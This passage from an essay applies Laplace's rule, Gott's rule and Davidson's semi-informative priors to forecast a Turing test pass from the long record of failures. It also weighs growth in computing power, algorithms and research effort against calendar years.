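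Shah also pointed to the lack of funding, and accused such critics of inconsistency because they called the test meaningless but were happy to serve as judges and show how poor the programs were. Shah (2009), in *Practical Turing Tests*, quotes her and Warwick's earlier conclusion that progress since ELIZA "may appear slow, but it is present". The programs' larger stores of replies and occasional feats of memory support this modest claim. "Zero progress" is an exaggeration even for chatbots. As a judgement on artificial intelligence in general, it rests on a contest that most researchers had avoided for 17 years.

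### The standing of the test in 2008

The winter 2008 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy said that the Loebner entrants "come nowhere near the standard that Turing envisaged", but added that Turing could have been badly wrong about the date and still have proposed a good test. In its view, a program that survived many long interrogations by skilled judges would have a strong claim to intelligence, while success in one short game against inexpert opponents, which Elbot had not achieved, would count for little.

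The encyclopedia found opinion "deeply divided" on whether researchers should try to pass the test. Some thought the goal was too difficult to be useful, some thought it was too narrow, some considered it entirely appropriate, and others wanted something more demanding. Those who called it too difficult included people who thought a pass was too far away to guide current work, and French, who doubted that it would ever come. The encyclopedia did not accept French's case. It suggested that a machine able to learn might pick up the associations he described, as children do.

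*Parsing the Turing Test*, edited by Epstein, Roberts and Beber (2009), was the other large reference work of the time, a collection of essays ten years in the making. One chapter mapped more than 800 arguments and counterarguments about the test. Dennett, who had chaired the prize committee for three years, called the contest a "truncated, dumbed down version" of Turing's test in his foreword, but he was glad of the debates it had provoked.

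When Epstein wrote the introduction in late 2007, more than 80 chatbots were running online around the clock, and he counted at least 20 of them as serious projects in artificial intelligence. He admitted that, by some measures, conversational programs had made relatively little progress since he first typed to ELIZA nearly four decades earlier. Back then, he would have guessed that truly intelligent machines would arrive soon. "I was wrong," he wrote, but he said in the same paragraph that they were still coming.

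## What the number of years alone can tell a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster in late 2008 knew nothing about the programs, only that 58 years had gone by without a pass. Two well-known rules for forecasting from such a run of failures both give a little over a 22% chance of a pass within the next 17 years, which is too high to call a pass "far off, or impossible". Other defensible assumptions give chances anywhere from 2% to 47%.

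### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, applies equally to events that have never happened.

A forecaster can treat each year since 1950 as a trial that either produces a pass or doesn't, and assume that the chance of a pass, *p*, is the same every year. The forecaster doesn't know *p*, so starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

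1. For any particular *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*.
2. The average of this over all values of *p* is ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1).
3. By the same reasoning, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1).
4. After *n* failures, the chance of *m* more is therefore (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).
5. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is what remains, *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

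After 58 years of failure, the chance of a pass in the next year is 1/60, or 1.7%. The chance of a pass within 17 years, by 2025, is 17/76, or 22%. The median wait is 59 years, since 59/118 is one half.

Unlike the wait at a known constant rate, this one grows with each failure, because each failure makes low values of *p* more credible. In 1991, after 41 failures, the median wait was 42 years, and each further year without a pass added a year to it.

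Jones and Bergen reported their pass in 2025, within the 17 years. That is consistent with Laplace's rule, which gave a pass in that period a 22% chance. It contradicts only the conclusion that the 58 years ruled out a pass by 2025, an inference the rule never supported.

### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993) reached nearly the same numbers without mentioning trials. He started from the Copernican principle, the idea in astronomy that we probably don't occupy a special place in the universe, and applied it to time. If nothing is special about the moment at which someone observes a thing, that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the thing's lifetime.

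For the Turing test, the lifetime being estimated is the wait for a pass. Let *T* be the number of years already waited and *r* the fraction of the whole wait they represent, so that the whole wait is *T*/*r*. If *r* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the chance that more than *m* years remain is *T*/(*T* + *m*). The median remaining wait therefore equals the time already waited, which in 2008 was 58 years. For a 95% interval, Gott excluded the first and last fortieths of the lifetime, so the remaining wait is between 1/39 and 39 times the time already waited. In 2008, that gave a range of about 1.5 to 2,262 years, with a pass between 2010 and 4270.

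Gott's formula, *T*/(*T* + *m*), is Laplace's (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1 + *m*) without the extra 1. The two converge as Laplace's trials get shorter. For a pass within 17 years, yearly trials give a probability of 22.4%, monthly trials give 204/901, or 22.6%, and the limit is Gott's 17/75, or 22.7%. Gott's assumption of a random moment has the same effect on the arithmetic as Laplace's assumption that all values of *p* are equally likely, so the agreement between the rules gives no additional reason to trust either one.

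Gott applied the rule widely. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) derives a total lifetime of 0.2 million to 8 million years for the human species, assuming only that the reader is a random intelligent observer. *Longevity of the human spaceflight program* (2007) uses the rule to argue for a colony on Mars within 45 years. Gott also tested it on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993. With one case still undecided, he reported that the 95% interval had been right 94.55% of the time, which works out at 295 of the 312 settled cases.

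That result is good, but it confirms the rule only for careers as a group. On a date picked at random, about 2.5% of hundreds of unrelated careers in progress should be in their first fortieth and 2.5% in their last. This does not make the interval a good forecast for any one leader, when an election date or a doctor's report would be far more informative. The same rule would give a woman of 90 an even chance of reaching 180, which is far too high. The physicist Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, saw "a grain of truth" in Gott's proposal but rejected the universal predictive power that Gott claimed for it.

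It is also doubtful that people were asking about the Turing test at an ordinary moment. They were asking in October 2008 because of a contest, and because the organiser said that two programs had come very close. If interest in a goal tends to grow as the goal gets nearer, most of the people who ever ask about it will ask late. Suppose the number of people asking doubles every ten years until a program passes. About half of them will then ask in the last ten years, so a typical asker should expect a much shorter wait than Gott's rule gives. Nobody in 2008 could have known whether interest was growing this way, but nobody had a reason to assume that it was constant either.

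### Changing the count and the prior

The count of 58 failures starts in 1950, when Turing published the proposal, but regular public attempts began only with the Loebner Prize in 1991. Eighteen contests had taken place by 2008. With 18 failures instead of 58, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/20 for a pass in the next year and 17/36, or 47%, for a pass within 17 years. Choosing a different first trial roughly doubles the 17-year forecast, although the history is the same.

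The other choice is the prior, the forecaster's belief about *p* before any trials. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explains a prior's effect in terms of imaginary observations made before the trials begin. Laplace's prior is equivalent to one success and one failure. After 58 real failures, there is one success in 60 observations, so the next-year probability is 1/60. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on values of *p* near 0 and 1, is equivalent to half a success and half a failure. It lowers the next-year probability to 0.5/59, or 1/118.

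| Trials counted | Prior | Next year | Within 17 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 years from 1950 | Laplace | 1.7% | 22% | 59 years |
| 58 years from 1950 | Jeffreys | 0.8% | 12% | about 175 years |
| 18 contests from 1991 | Laplace | 5.0% | 47% | 19 years |
| 18 contests from 1991 | Jeffreys | 2.6% | 28% | about 55 years |

Statisticians regard both priors as ways of expressing ignorance, yet one gives a median wait about three times as long as the other. Davidson's rule of thumb is that, with half a virtual success, something that has lasted *Y* years should last roughly another 2*Y*. The 2*Y* figure is the reciprocal of the chance that it ends in the next year, and the median wait is longer than that.

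Both priors also start from an absurd figure, a 50% chance that the first trial succeeds. Someone who applied Laplace's rule in October 1950 would have put the chance of a pass by 1960 at 10/11, or 91%. Davidson makes this complaint about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as programs that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He also points out that the ten-year figure depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with monthly ones. After fifty-eight years of failure, the length of a trial makes almost no difference to the forecast, but the initial optimism still raises it, since a forecaster who began with a more sensible figure would end up with a lower one.

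### Two assumptions that fail

Laplace's rule treats the trials as exchangeable, meaning their order doesn't matter, so a failure in 1951 counts as much as a failure in 2008. But in 1951 nobody had a program to enter, ELIZA was still 15 years away, and there was no regular contest for most of the next four decades. A year in which nobody tries gives little evidence about the chance that an attempt would succeed.

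Neglect delays a pass as surely as difficulty does, so idle years help forecast when a pass will happen as long as the neglect continues. They become a poor guide if people start trying in earnest. Counting only contests doesn't give 18 independent attempts either, because developers entered improved versions of the same chatbots year after year, and the rules changed. A strict forecaster might exclude every contest that the leading researchers avoided, which could leave almost no trials. With none at all, Laplace's rule goes back to its optimistic starting estimate, a 17/18, or 94%, chance of a pass within 17 years.

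The other assumption is that the hazard rate is constant. In the standard theory this follows from exchangeability, because an endless series of exchangeable trials behaves as if each had the same unknown chance of success. It is treated separately here because it can fail even when people try equally hard every year, since better tools could raise the chance of success or the easy ideas could run out and lower it.

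Suppose the chance of a machine passing the Turing test was 1 in 100,000 in the first year and doubled every five years. It would reach only 2.7% by the 58th year, and the chance of no pass in all 58 years would be 81%. A constant chance of 0.36% a year gives the same 81%. The delay is therefore equally likely under both assumptions and isn't evidence for one over the other. But over the next 17 years, a pass is 6% likely if the chance stays constant and 89% likely if it keeps doubling every five years.

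Choosing the prior on *p* more carefully can't fix this, because the doubling history has no single *p*. To choose between 6% and 89%, a forecaster has to know something about what was changing.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson kept the trials but replaced the claim of total ignorance with rough historical knowledge, which is why he called his priors "semi-informative". As Epoch AI, a research group, explains his model, each calendar year is one attempt at building AGI, with a constant but unknown probability of success. A forecaster has to supply four things:

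- the chance of success on the first trial, before anyone has failed
- the number of virtual successes, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate
- the date from which failures count
- the definition of a trial, which need not be a calendar year and can be an amount of labour or computing power

If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, then after *n* failures the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1.

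Davidson looked for a sensible *N* in the record of other ambitious projects. He listed 11 technologies and advances that serious scientific fields had achieved, with a median completion time of 75 years. The first-year chances he drew from them ranged from a floor of 1/3,000 to an optimistic 1/50. He also derived a figure below 1/130 from the rarity of inventions that transform work and society, and one of about 1/170 from notable mathematical conjectures. He considered all these arguments fairly weak, favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and settled on 1/300. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, which blended several definitions of a trial and allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible. Other inputs he found plausible gave chances from 1% to 18%.

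We can apply the same method to the Turing test to separate what the forecaster believed in 1950 from the evidence of the next 58 years. The table assumes one trial a year from 1950 and one virtual success.

| First-year chance | Pass within 17 years, as seen in 1950 | Pass within 17 years, as seen in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 22% |
| 1/50 | 26% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 15% | 10% |
| 1/300 | 5.4% | 4.5% |
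| 1/1,000 | 1.7% | 1.6% |

The more careful method gives a lower chance of success than Laplace's rule, but this lends little support to the argument from elapsed time, because the chance in the lower rows was low from the start. Someone who started at 1/300 had already put it at 5.4% before any failures, and 58 failures lowered it by less than one percentage point. The years make a large difference only for someone who expected quick success. Davidson drew the same conclusion about AGI, writing that the failure so far is not strong evidence for a low chance by 2036. His range is also probably too low for the Turing test, since fooling people in a short conversation is a smaller task than matching them at everything.

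The method also shows how people could come to believe that a pass was impossible just because none had happened yet. Suppose a forecaster in 1950 gave a 10% chance that a pass was impossible and otherwise followed Laplace's rule, which sets the first-year chance at 1/2. After 58 failures, the chance of impossibility would have risen to 87%. With a first-year chance of 1/100, it would have risen only to 15%. The long delay looks like proof of impossibility mainly to people who had expected a pass almost at once. Davidson found the same effect for AGI and took it as a reason to distrust high first-trial chances.

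He acknowledged the framework's faults. It assumes a constant chance of success on every trial, which he called unrealistic. It leaves out how close the goal is and how fast people are approaching it, which some would regard as the best evidence available. The results also depend heavily on the chance assigned to the first trial, which he chose by judgement. One could add that it is unclear what counts as the first trial for the Turing test, since it might be Turing's paper, ELIZA or the contest of 1991.

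Davidson had a partial answer to the complaint about constancy. He also tried models in which a project must complete several steps in order. The chance of success on the next trial in these models is tiny at first, climbs to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, their forecasts came within a factor of two of his simpler model's, because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain must allow that there may be only one. This answer works for a forecaster who knows nothing about the steps, but not for one who can see that they are getting easier. Davidson also said that he had examined only a few such models.

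### Open problems in mathematics

Davidson thought the mathematical conjectures were the least relevant of his comparisons but had the best data. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* recorded when mathematicians proposed and settled conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. The time to resolution closely fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years, which is what a constant hazard rate of about 0.7% a year would produce. AI Impacts warned that the sample was probably biased, since people remember some conjectures and forget others. Even so, this was far better evidence for a constant rate than anyone had for the Turing test.

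The rate at which open problems were resolved jumped in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months, during a wave of results by AI systems. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

At AI Impacts' rate, 100 open problems should yield about one solution every year and a half, or a third of a solution in six months. If the problems were solved independently, the chance of 32 solutions in six months would be less than one in 10^50. Gott's rule also gives far fewer than 32. Most famous problems are more than 20 years old, and for problems older than about 20 years, the bottom of his 95% interval is more than six months away, so no more than two or three in 100 should be solved within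 six months.

The solutions arrived together because they had a common cause. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the 4,000 open problems it had given to a single unreleased model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the work took weeks. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, another 27% settled special cases, and the release covered 90 problems from a list of the top 500. Gott's rule worked for world leaders because they leave office for mostly separate reasons, but it can't account for one new tool that works on hundreds of problems at once.

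The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was 166 years old in November 2025. Gott's rule would then have given a median of another 166 years until a proof, with a lower limit of about four. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it a year later with the company's Claude models. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. They were also wrong, but by nine years rather than a century and a half, presumably because they considered more than the problem's age.

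This comparison is limited because people notice the old goals that are suddenly reached more than the many that are not. Even in mathematics, 68 of the 100 problems on djbinder's list were still open, and OpenAI's model produced nothing publishable on most of the 4,000 it tried. A forecaster in 2008 could not have concluded that the Turing test was about to be passed. But the mathematical record undermines the idea that it is safe to assume a constant rate will continue, even one that has fit the data well for generations.

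### What the delay rules out

The 58 years without a pass are evidence that the test was not easy. A forecaster who starts with Laplace's prior would, after 58 failures, be 95% confident that the yearly chance of a pass is below 5%. The record is still evidence of difficulty if the chance varied from year to year. If the yearly chances are small and add up to *S*, the probability of no pass is roughly e^(−*S*), which is less than 5% when *S* is above 3. With a 10% chance every year from ELIZA onwards, the probability of 42 straight failures would have been only about 1%.

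This limit applies to the sum of the chances up to 2008, so it restricts the yearly chance tightly in the early decades and loosely in the last few years. If each of the 18 Loebner contests had a 10% chance of producing a pass, there would still be about a 15% chance that all 18 ended without one. The number of years without a pass therefore gave someone in 2008 no strong reason to doubt that a pass had recently become a real possibility.

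From the delay alone, a person with no other information could also have made a reasonable starting estimate of something like a 1% or 2% chance of a pass each year. At that rate, a pass at the next contest would be unlikely, but one within a working lifetime would be quite likely. Other evidence can easily change such an estimate. When Davidson added one judgement from outside his model, that AGI would not arrive by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%.

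## Calendar years against computing power, data and effort

Laplace's and Gott's rules give every year since 1950 the same weight, although a researcher in 2007 had vastly more computing power than one in 1957. Turing instead estimated how much memory and programming the game would need, and calculated that sixty programmers could do the work in about fifty years. By 2008 computers had far more memory than he had estimated was needed, but nobody had employed sixty programmers to do the work.

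### Turing's budget

Turing first considered how much memory a machine would need. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, or bits. He favoured the lower figures and believed that people used only a very small fraction of this storage for the higher types of thinking. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 bits, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, to play the game satisfactorily, at least against a blind man.

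The computer then running at Manchester held about 165,000 bits. Turing's target was about 6,000 times as much, which is between 12 and 13 doublings. Computers could reach it in fifty years even if their memory doubled only every four years. Turing thought existing computers were probably fast enough already, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

The remaining problem was the programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working at that pace might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work.

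60 workers × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

The product slightly exceeds the 10^9 bits of memory if the programmers work every day of the year, but falls to 7.5 × 10^8 if they work 250 days. Turing may have chosen the number of workers to fit a date he already had in mind. Either way, his fifty years represented an amount of work, 3,000 years of one programmer's time, as well as a date. By the same arithmetic, 600 programmers would need five years and six would need 500.

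Turing wrote of this plan that "some more expeditious method seems desirable," and he proposed instead a "child machine" that would learn most of what it needed. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. Programmers would write the mechanism, and teachers would fill the sheets, which he expected to take about as much work as educating a human child. The experimenter would test one machine, change it and test it again. Turing likened this to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a suitable change. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

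### What had arrived by 2008

Computers reached the memory size Turing predicted earlier than he expected. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that supercomputers in 1990 had a billion bytes of memory, eight times Turing's figure. By 2008 a cheap laptop had as much.

Nobody seems to have added up the labour that went into the imitation game, but ALICE, with its tens of thousands of handwritten rules, gives a rough idea. If it had 50,000 rules of 100 characters each, at eight bits a character, they would take up 4 × 10^7 bits, or 4% of the 10^9 bits in Turing's prediction. ALICE was one of the larger efforts, since most researchers had left the game to amateurs.

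Researchers had also built machines that learn, but for other tasks. Moravec describes Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992. It learned to detect words from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Among the chatbots in the 2008 final, Jabberwacky came closest to Turing's child machine. It stored what users typed but had little mechanism for making sense of it.

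The language models that passed in 2025 resemble Turing's second plan more than his first, since they acquire most of their abilities in training. Turing was also wrong about speed, at least for this method. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimate that by early 2022, training one of the largest systems took about 8 × 10^23 calculations. The earliest electronic computers, which Moravec estimates did a few thousand calculations a second, would have needed trillions of years to do that many.

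Turing's date therefore passed without anyone trying either plan. The missed date is evidence that he misjudged what people would choose to work on, and weaker evidence about how much work the game required.

### Seventeen years against fifty-eight

Suppose that an input to research, such as computing power, doubles every two years. From 2008 to 2025, the total used since 1950 would then double about eight and a half times, reaching about 362 (2^8.5) times its 2008 level. Researchers would therefore use about 361 times as much in those 17 years as in the 58 years before them. If the yearly input had stayed constant, they would have used only 17/58, or 29%, as much.

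Input was spread just as unevenly over the years before 2008. Half of the total up to that date came in the last two years, and about one part in 23,000 came in the first 29 years. If the chance of a pass depends on the total input, a failure in 1960 is very weak evidence about the chance of a pass in 2020.

Some recent models of research leave out the calendar altogether. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

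(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

In Tadepalli's model, doubling both computing power and the number of people working on a problem doubles the rate of progress, while doubling only computing power raises it by 37%. If computing power grew a thousandfold while the number of people fell to a hundredth, progress would be only about 1.8 times as fast. Tadepalli applies the model to one modern company, so these figures may not apply to the chatbots of the 1980s. But the model illustrates how having few people working on a problem could have cancelled most of the benefit of better computers.

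### How fast the inputs grew

Computing power is the easiest input to measure. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone machine learning systems from 1952 to 2022 and estimated how many calculations it took to train each one. From 1952 to 2010 the number rose from about 30,000 to 2 × 10^14, doubling every 21.3 months. After 2010 it doubled every 5.7 months. Growth sped up without a visible jump in the number of calculations, and dating the change to 2012 instead of 2010 makes little difference. The 21.3-month estimate is based on only 19 systems, and a doubling time anywhere from 17 to 29 months would fit them.

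Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in training has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more money. Over 15 years, that rate multiplies computing power by about 4.5 billion, compared with about 350 at the earlier doubling time.

Moravec gives a different account of the period before 1990. In *ROBOT* (1998), he argues that the typical artificial intelligence program ran at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) in 1960 and still did in 1990. Computers became much cheaper, but researchers' funding shrank, and they used the savings to buy more machines instead of more powerful ones. According to *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, programs in the early 1960s ran on the supercomputers of the day, but once the field looked less promising, researchers kept using old hardware while weapons laboratories continued to upgrade.

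From 1990 the computing power available to a program doubled every year, and *AI's Sudden Boil* puts it at 1,000 MIPS in 2000. By these figures, a program running throughout 2000 could do more than thirty times as much computing as one that ran continuously from 1960 to 1990.

Even 1,000 MIPS was very little by Moravec's estimate of what the brain does. He reasoned from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye:

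1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 100 million MIPS.

The third step assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. If Moravec was even roughly right, AI researchers in 2000 typically had enough computing power to match one retina. The largest supercomputers of 1998 came within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the whole brain, but he did not expect anyone to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate a person, because real people were plentiful. He expected cheap machines to reach that power in the 2020s.

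In a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a critic asked whose computer mattered for progress. If progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, a laboratory could speed it up by firing most of its researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the field's most powerful machine, Moravec needed to show that the power of that machine had also stood still. The objection is a good one because the figures of Sevilla and colleagues imply that training computation grew about 120,000-fold between 1960 and 1990. Both accounts may be right, since Sevilla and colleagues counted every calculation in the training runs of milestone systems, while Moravec described the speed of ordinary machines.

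Moravec's best evidence is chess, the main exception to the freeze in computing power. Because chess was prestigious, large companies lent their best computers and researchers built special hardware for it. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined moves at a speed that Moravec equated with 3 million MIPS. Chess also attracted more talent and attention than most problems, so comparing it with them cannot isolate the effect of hardware. But it does show how much progress was possible on a goal that people were willing to fund, and at that time they were not willing to fund the Turing test.

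Training data and labour are harder to measure than computing power. Sevilla and colleagues called computing power the easiest factor behind progress to quantify, and left data for later work. The number of computers used in AI research rose greatly between 1960 and 1990, which suggests that the number of researchers did too.

AI systems have recently begun to do some of the research work. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the evaluation organisation METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, after allowing for the extra computing power the company would have bought to test its researchers' ideas.

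### Better methods as an input

Better algorithms let researchers do more with the same hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) measures this effect by placing many tests and models on one numerical scale, so that even models that never took the same test can be compared. It then separates gains due to more training computation from gains due to better software. In a summary of the work, Epoch AI reports that each year developers need about one-sixth as much computation as the year before to reach the same level of ability.

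Estimates of algorithmic progress vary a lot. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an earlier estimate of about 3× per year for 2012 to 2023 and gives 16× to 60× per year for 2023 to 2025. The higher estimate measures the yearly fall in the computing power needed to match a level that some model had already reached, and it includes improvements made after the main stage of training.

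If the sixfold figure is about right, growth in hardware alone considerably understates the change. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Multiplying the two rates gives the equivalent of a thirtyfold increase every year.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that algorithmic progress had become the main source of growth in AI capability, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments as well as for the final training run.

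### More of the wrong method

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known critic of early AI research, would not have accepted growing inputs as evidence of progress. In 1965 he compared the field's claims to those of a man who climbs a tree and says he is getting closer to the moon. Dreyfus thought that researchers were trying to write explicit rules for abilities that people exercise without following rules. If so, more rules and faster computers would not bring them closer to reproducing those abilities. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that the computers were good enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

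The chatbots are evidence for Dreyfus's view on this point. A 361-fold increase in inputs would not have improved them much if programmers had used it all to write more stored replies.

But his argument does not support the argument from elapsed time. If researchers spent the 58 years on the wrong method, those years are poor evidence about how long the right one would take.

Dreyfus's reply also treats the choice of method as separate from the amount of computing power, but the two are often linked. Moravec observed that at 1 MIPS the best vision programs were carefully crafted by hand, while at 100 MIPS a program could weigh so many possibilities that learning adjusted it better than overworked programmers could. Programs that read printed text changed in this way. In the late 1980s, at about 10 MIPS, they relied on handmade detectors for the parts of letters. Once computers passed 100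 MIPS, the programs began learning unusual typefaces from examples.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that, at large scale, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives the same benefit as using 10 to 50 times as much computing power. Some other innovations that depend on scale gave almost no benefit in small experiments, or made results worse. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger.

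A researcher with a small computer could therefore try the right idea, see no benefit and reasonably abandon it. Discovering a method can also take a lot of hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that developers sometimes have to train large models to find out whether an improvement works, and that they need many chips to test new ways of dividing work among them.

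Dreyfus was right that more resources don't guarantee progress, and he could fairly have added that nobody in 2008 knew which method would work. More computing power let people usefully try more methods, but they still had to apply those methods to conversation.

### Counting doublings instead of years

A better argument for counting calendar years is that progress may depend much more on how many times the input doubles than on its total. Going from one computer to two might help as much as going from a million to two million, because researchers find the easy improvements first. In that case the 361-fold figure is misleading, since it represents only eight and a half doublings, after 29 in the previous 58 years.

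If an input doubles every *d* years, then *m* years contain *m*/*d* doublings. If *d* never changes and each doubling brings the same chance of success, then equal numbers of years also bring equal chances. The hazard rate is therefore constant, and calendar years are a suitable measure. Gott's rule gives a 23% chance of a pass in the 17 years after 2008 whether one counts in years or in doublings.

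Some evidence suggests that each doubling of inputs adds about the same amount to model ability. Developers have multiplied their inputs each year, while the best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of model ability, has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. However, an index constructed differently could have shown a curve.

The reply fails when the growth rate changes, and the growth rate of training computation changed in about 2010. By Sevilla and colleagues' figures, training computation doubled about 33 times in the 58 years from 1952 to 2010. At the later rate of one doubling every 5.7 months, the next 33 would take less than 16 years. So even someone who counts only doublings should treat the 15 years after 2010 as roughly equal to the whole earlier history of machine learning.

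The table applies Gott's rule as of 2008, using different measures of elapsed time. It uses a doubling time of 21.3 months up to 2010 and the rate shown after that.

| Clock | Before 2008 | 2008 to 2025 | Chance of a pass by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 58 | 17 | 23% |
| Doublings, if the old rate had continued | 32.7 | 9.6 | 23% |
| Doublings, at one every 9 months from 2010 | 32.7 | 21.1 | 39% |
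| Doublings, at 4.4 times a year from 2010 | 32.7 | 33.2 | 50% |

Nine months is the slow end of the range that Sevilla and colleagues give for the period after 2010. No one could have forecast the 50% figure in 2008, because it uses growth that had not happened yet. It also has the other weaknesses of Gott's rule. But counting calendar years and counting doublings give results that differ by a factor of two over the same 17 years, even though both methods start from the logarithmic assumption that was meant to justify using calendar years.

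Growth rates have also changed since then, and some have fallen. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year, which no company can sustain indefinitely. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress accelerated in April 2024, after which the best score on Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast as in the previous two years.

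The largest recent change is in pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, and about seven times as fast from February 2026. According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in the ability index.

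Loss is also an incomplete measure of progress. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not capture what models learn in the later stage of training, when developers reward good results. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet from 2024 and 2025 had almost the same loss, but their scores on the company's version of the index rose from 130 to 140.5.

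A forecaster in 2008 could not have known that growth would speed up in 2010, but Moravec had reported in 1998 that it had sped up before. By his figures, computers doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Over 17 years, doubling every two years multiplies capacity by 362, while doubling every year multiplies it by 131,072. Anyone who measured progress in calendar years in 2008 had to assume steady growth, despite this published record.

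## Why the contest score did not measure distance to the goal

A forecaster in 2008 could have extended a straight line from 0% in 1950 through Elbot's 25%. The line rises by about 0.43 percentage points a year, but the 0% is an assumption, because there was no program to test in 1950. Other starting points are at least as defensible and give very different forecast dates.

| Line to 25% in 2008 from | Reaches 30% | Reaches 50% |
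|---|---|---|
| 0% in 1950, with no program | 2020 | 2066 |
| 23% in 1966, ELIZA's score in a later experiment | 2113 | 2533 |
| 50% in 1991, the first Loebner winner's score | never | never |

The third line slopes downwards and reaches 0% in 2025, the year Jones and Bergen reported a pass. It is not credible, because the judges of 1991 had to follow much gentler rules. But the first line is no better, and all three depend on the assumption that equal gains in the score represent equal progress.

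### A score that stays flat until late

Suppose that 40% of interrogators guess, because they are bored or have wasted their questions. In a three-party test half of them will pick the machine however bad it is, so no program's expected score can fall below 20%. The other 60% pay attention, and their chance of picking the machine depends on *g*, the gap in conversational skill between the human witness and the machine. A logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, turns the gap into a probability:

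deception rate = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1/(1 + e^*g*)

This is an illustration with made-up numbers, and nobody has measured *g*. The last column repeats the calculation with 20% of interrogators guessing.

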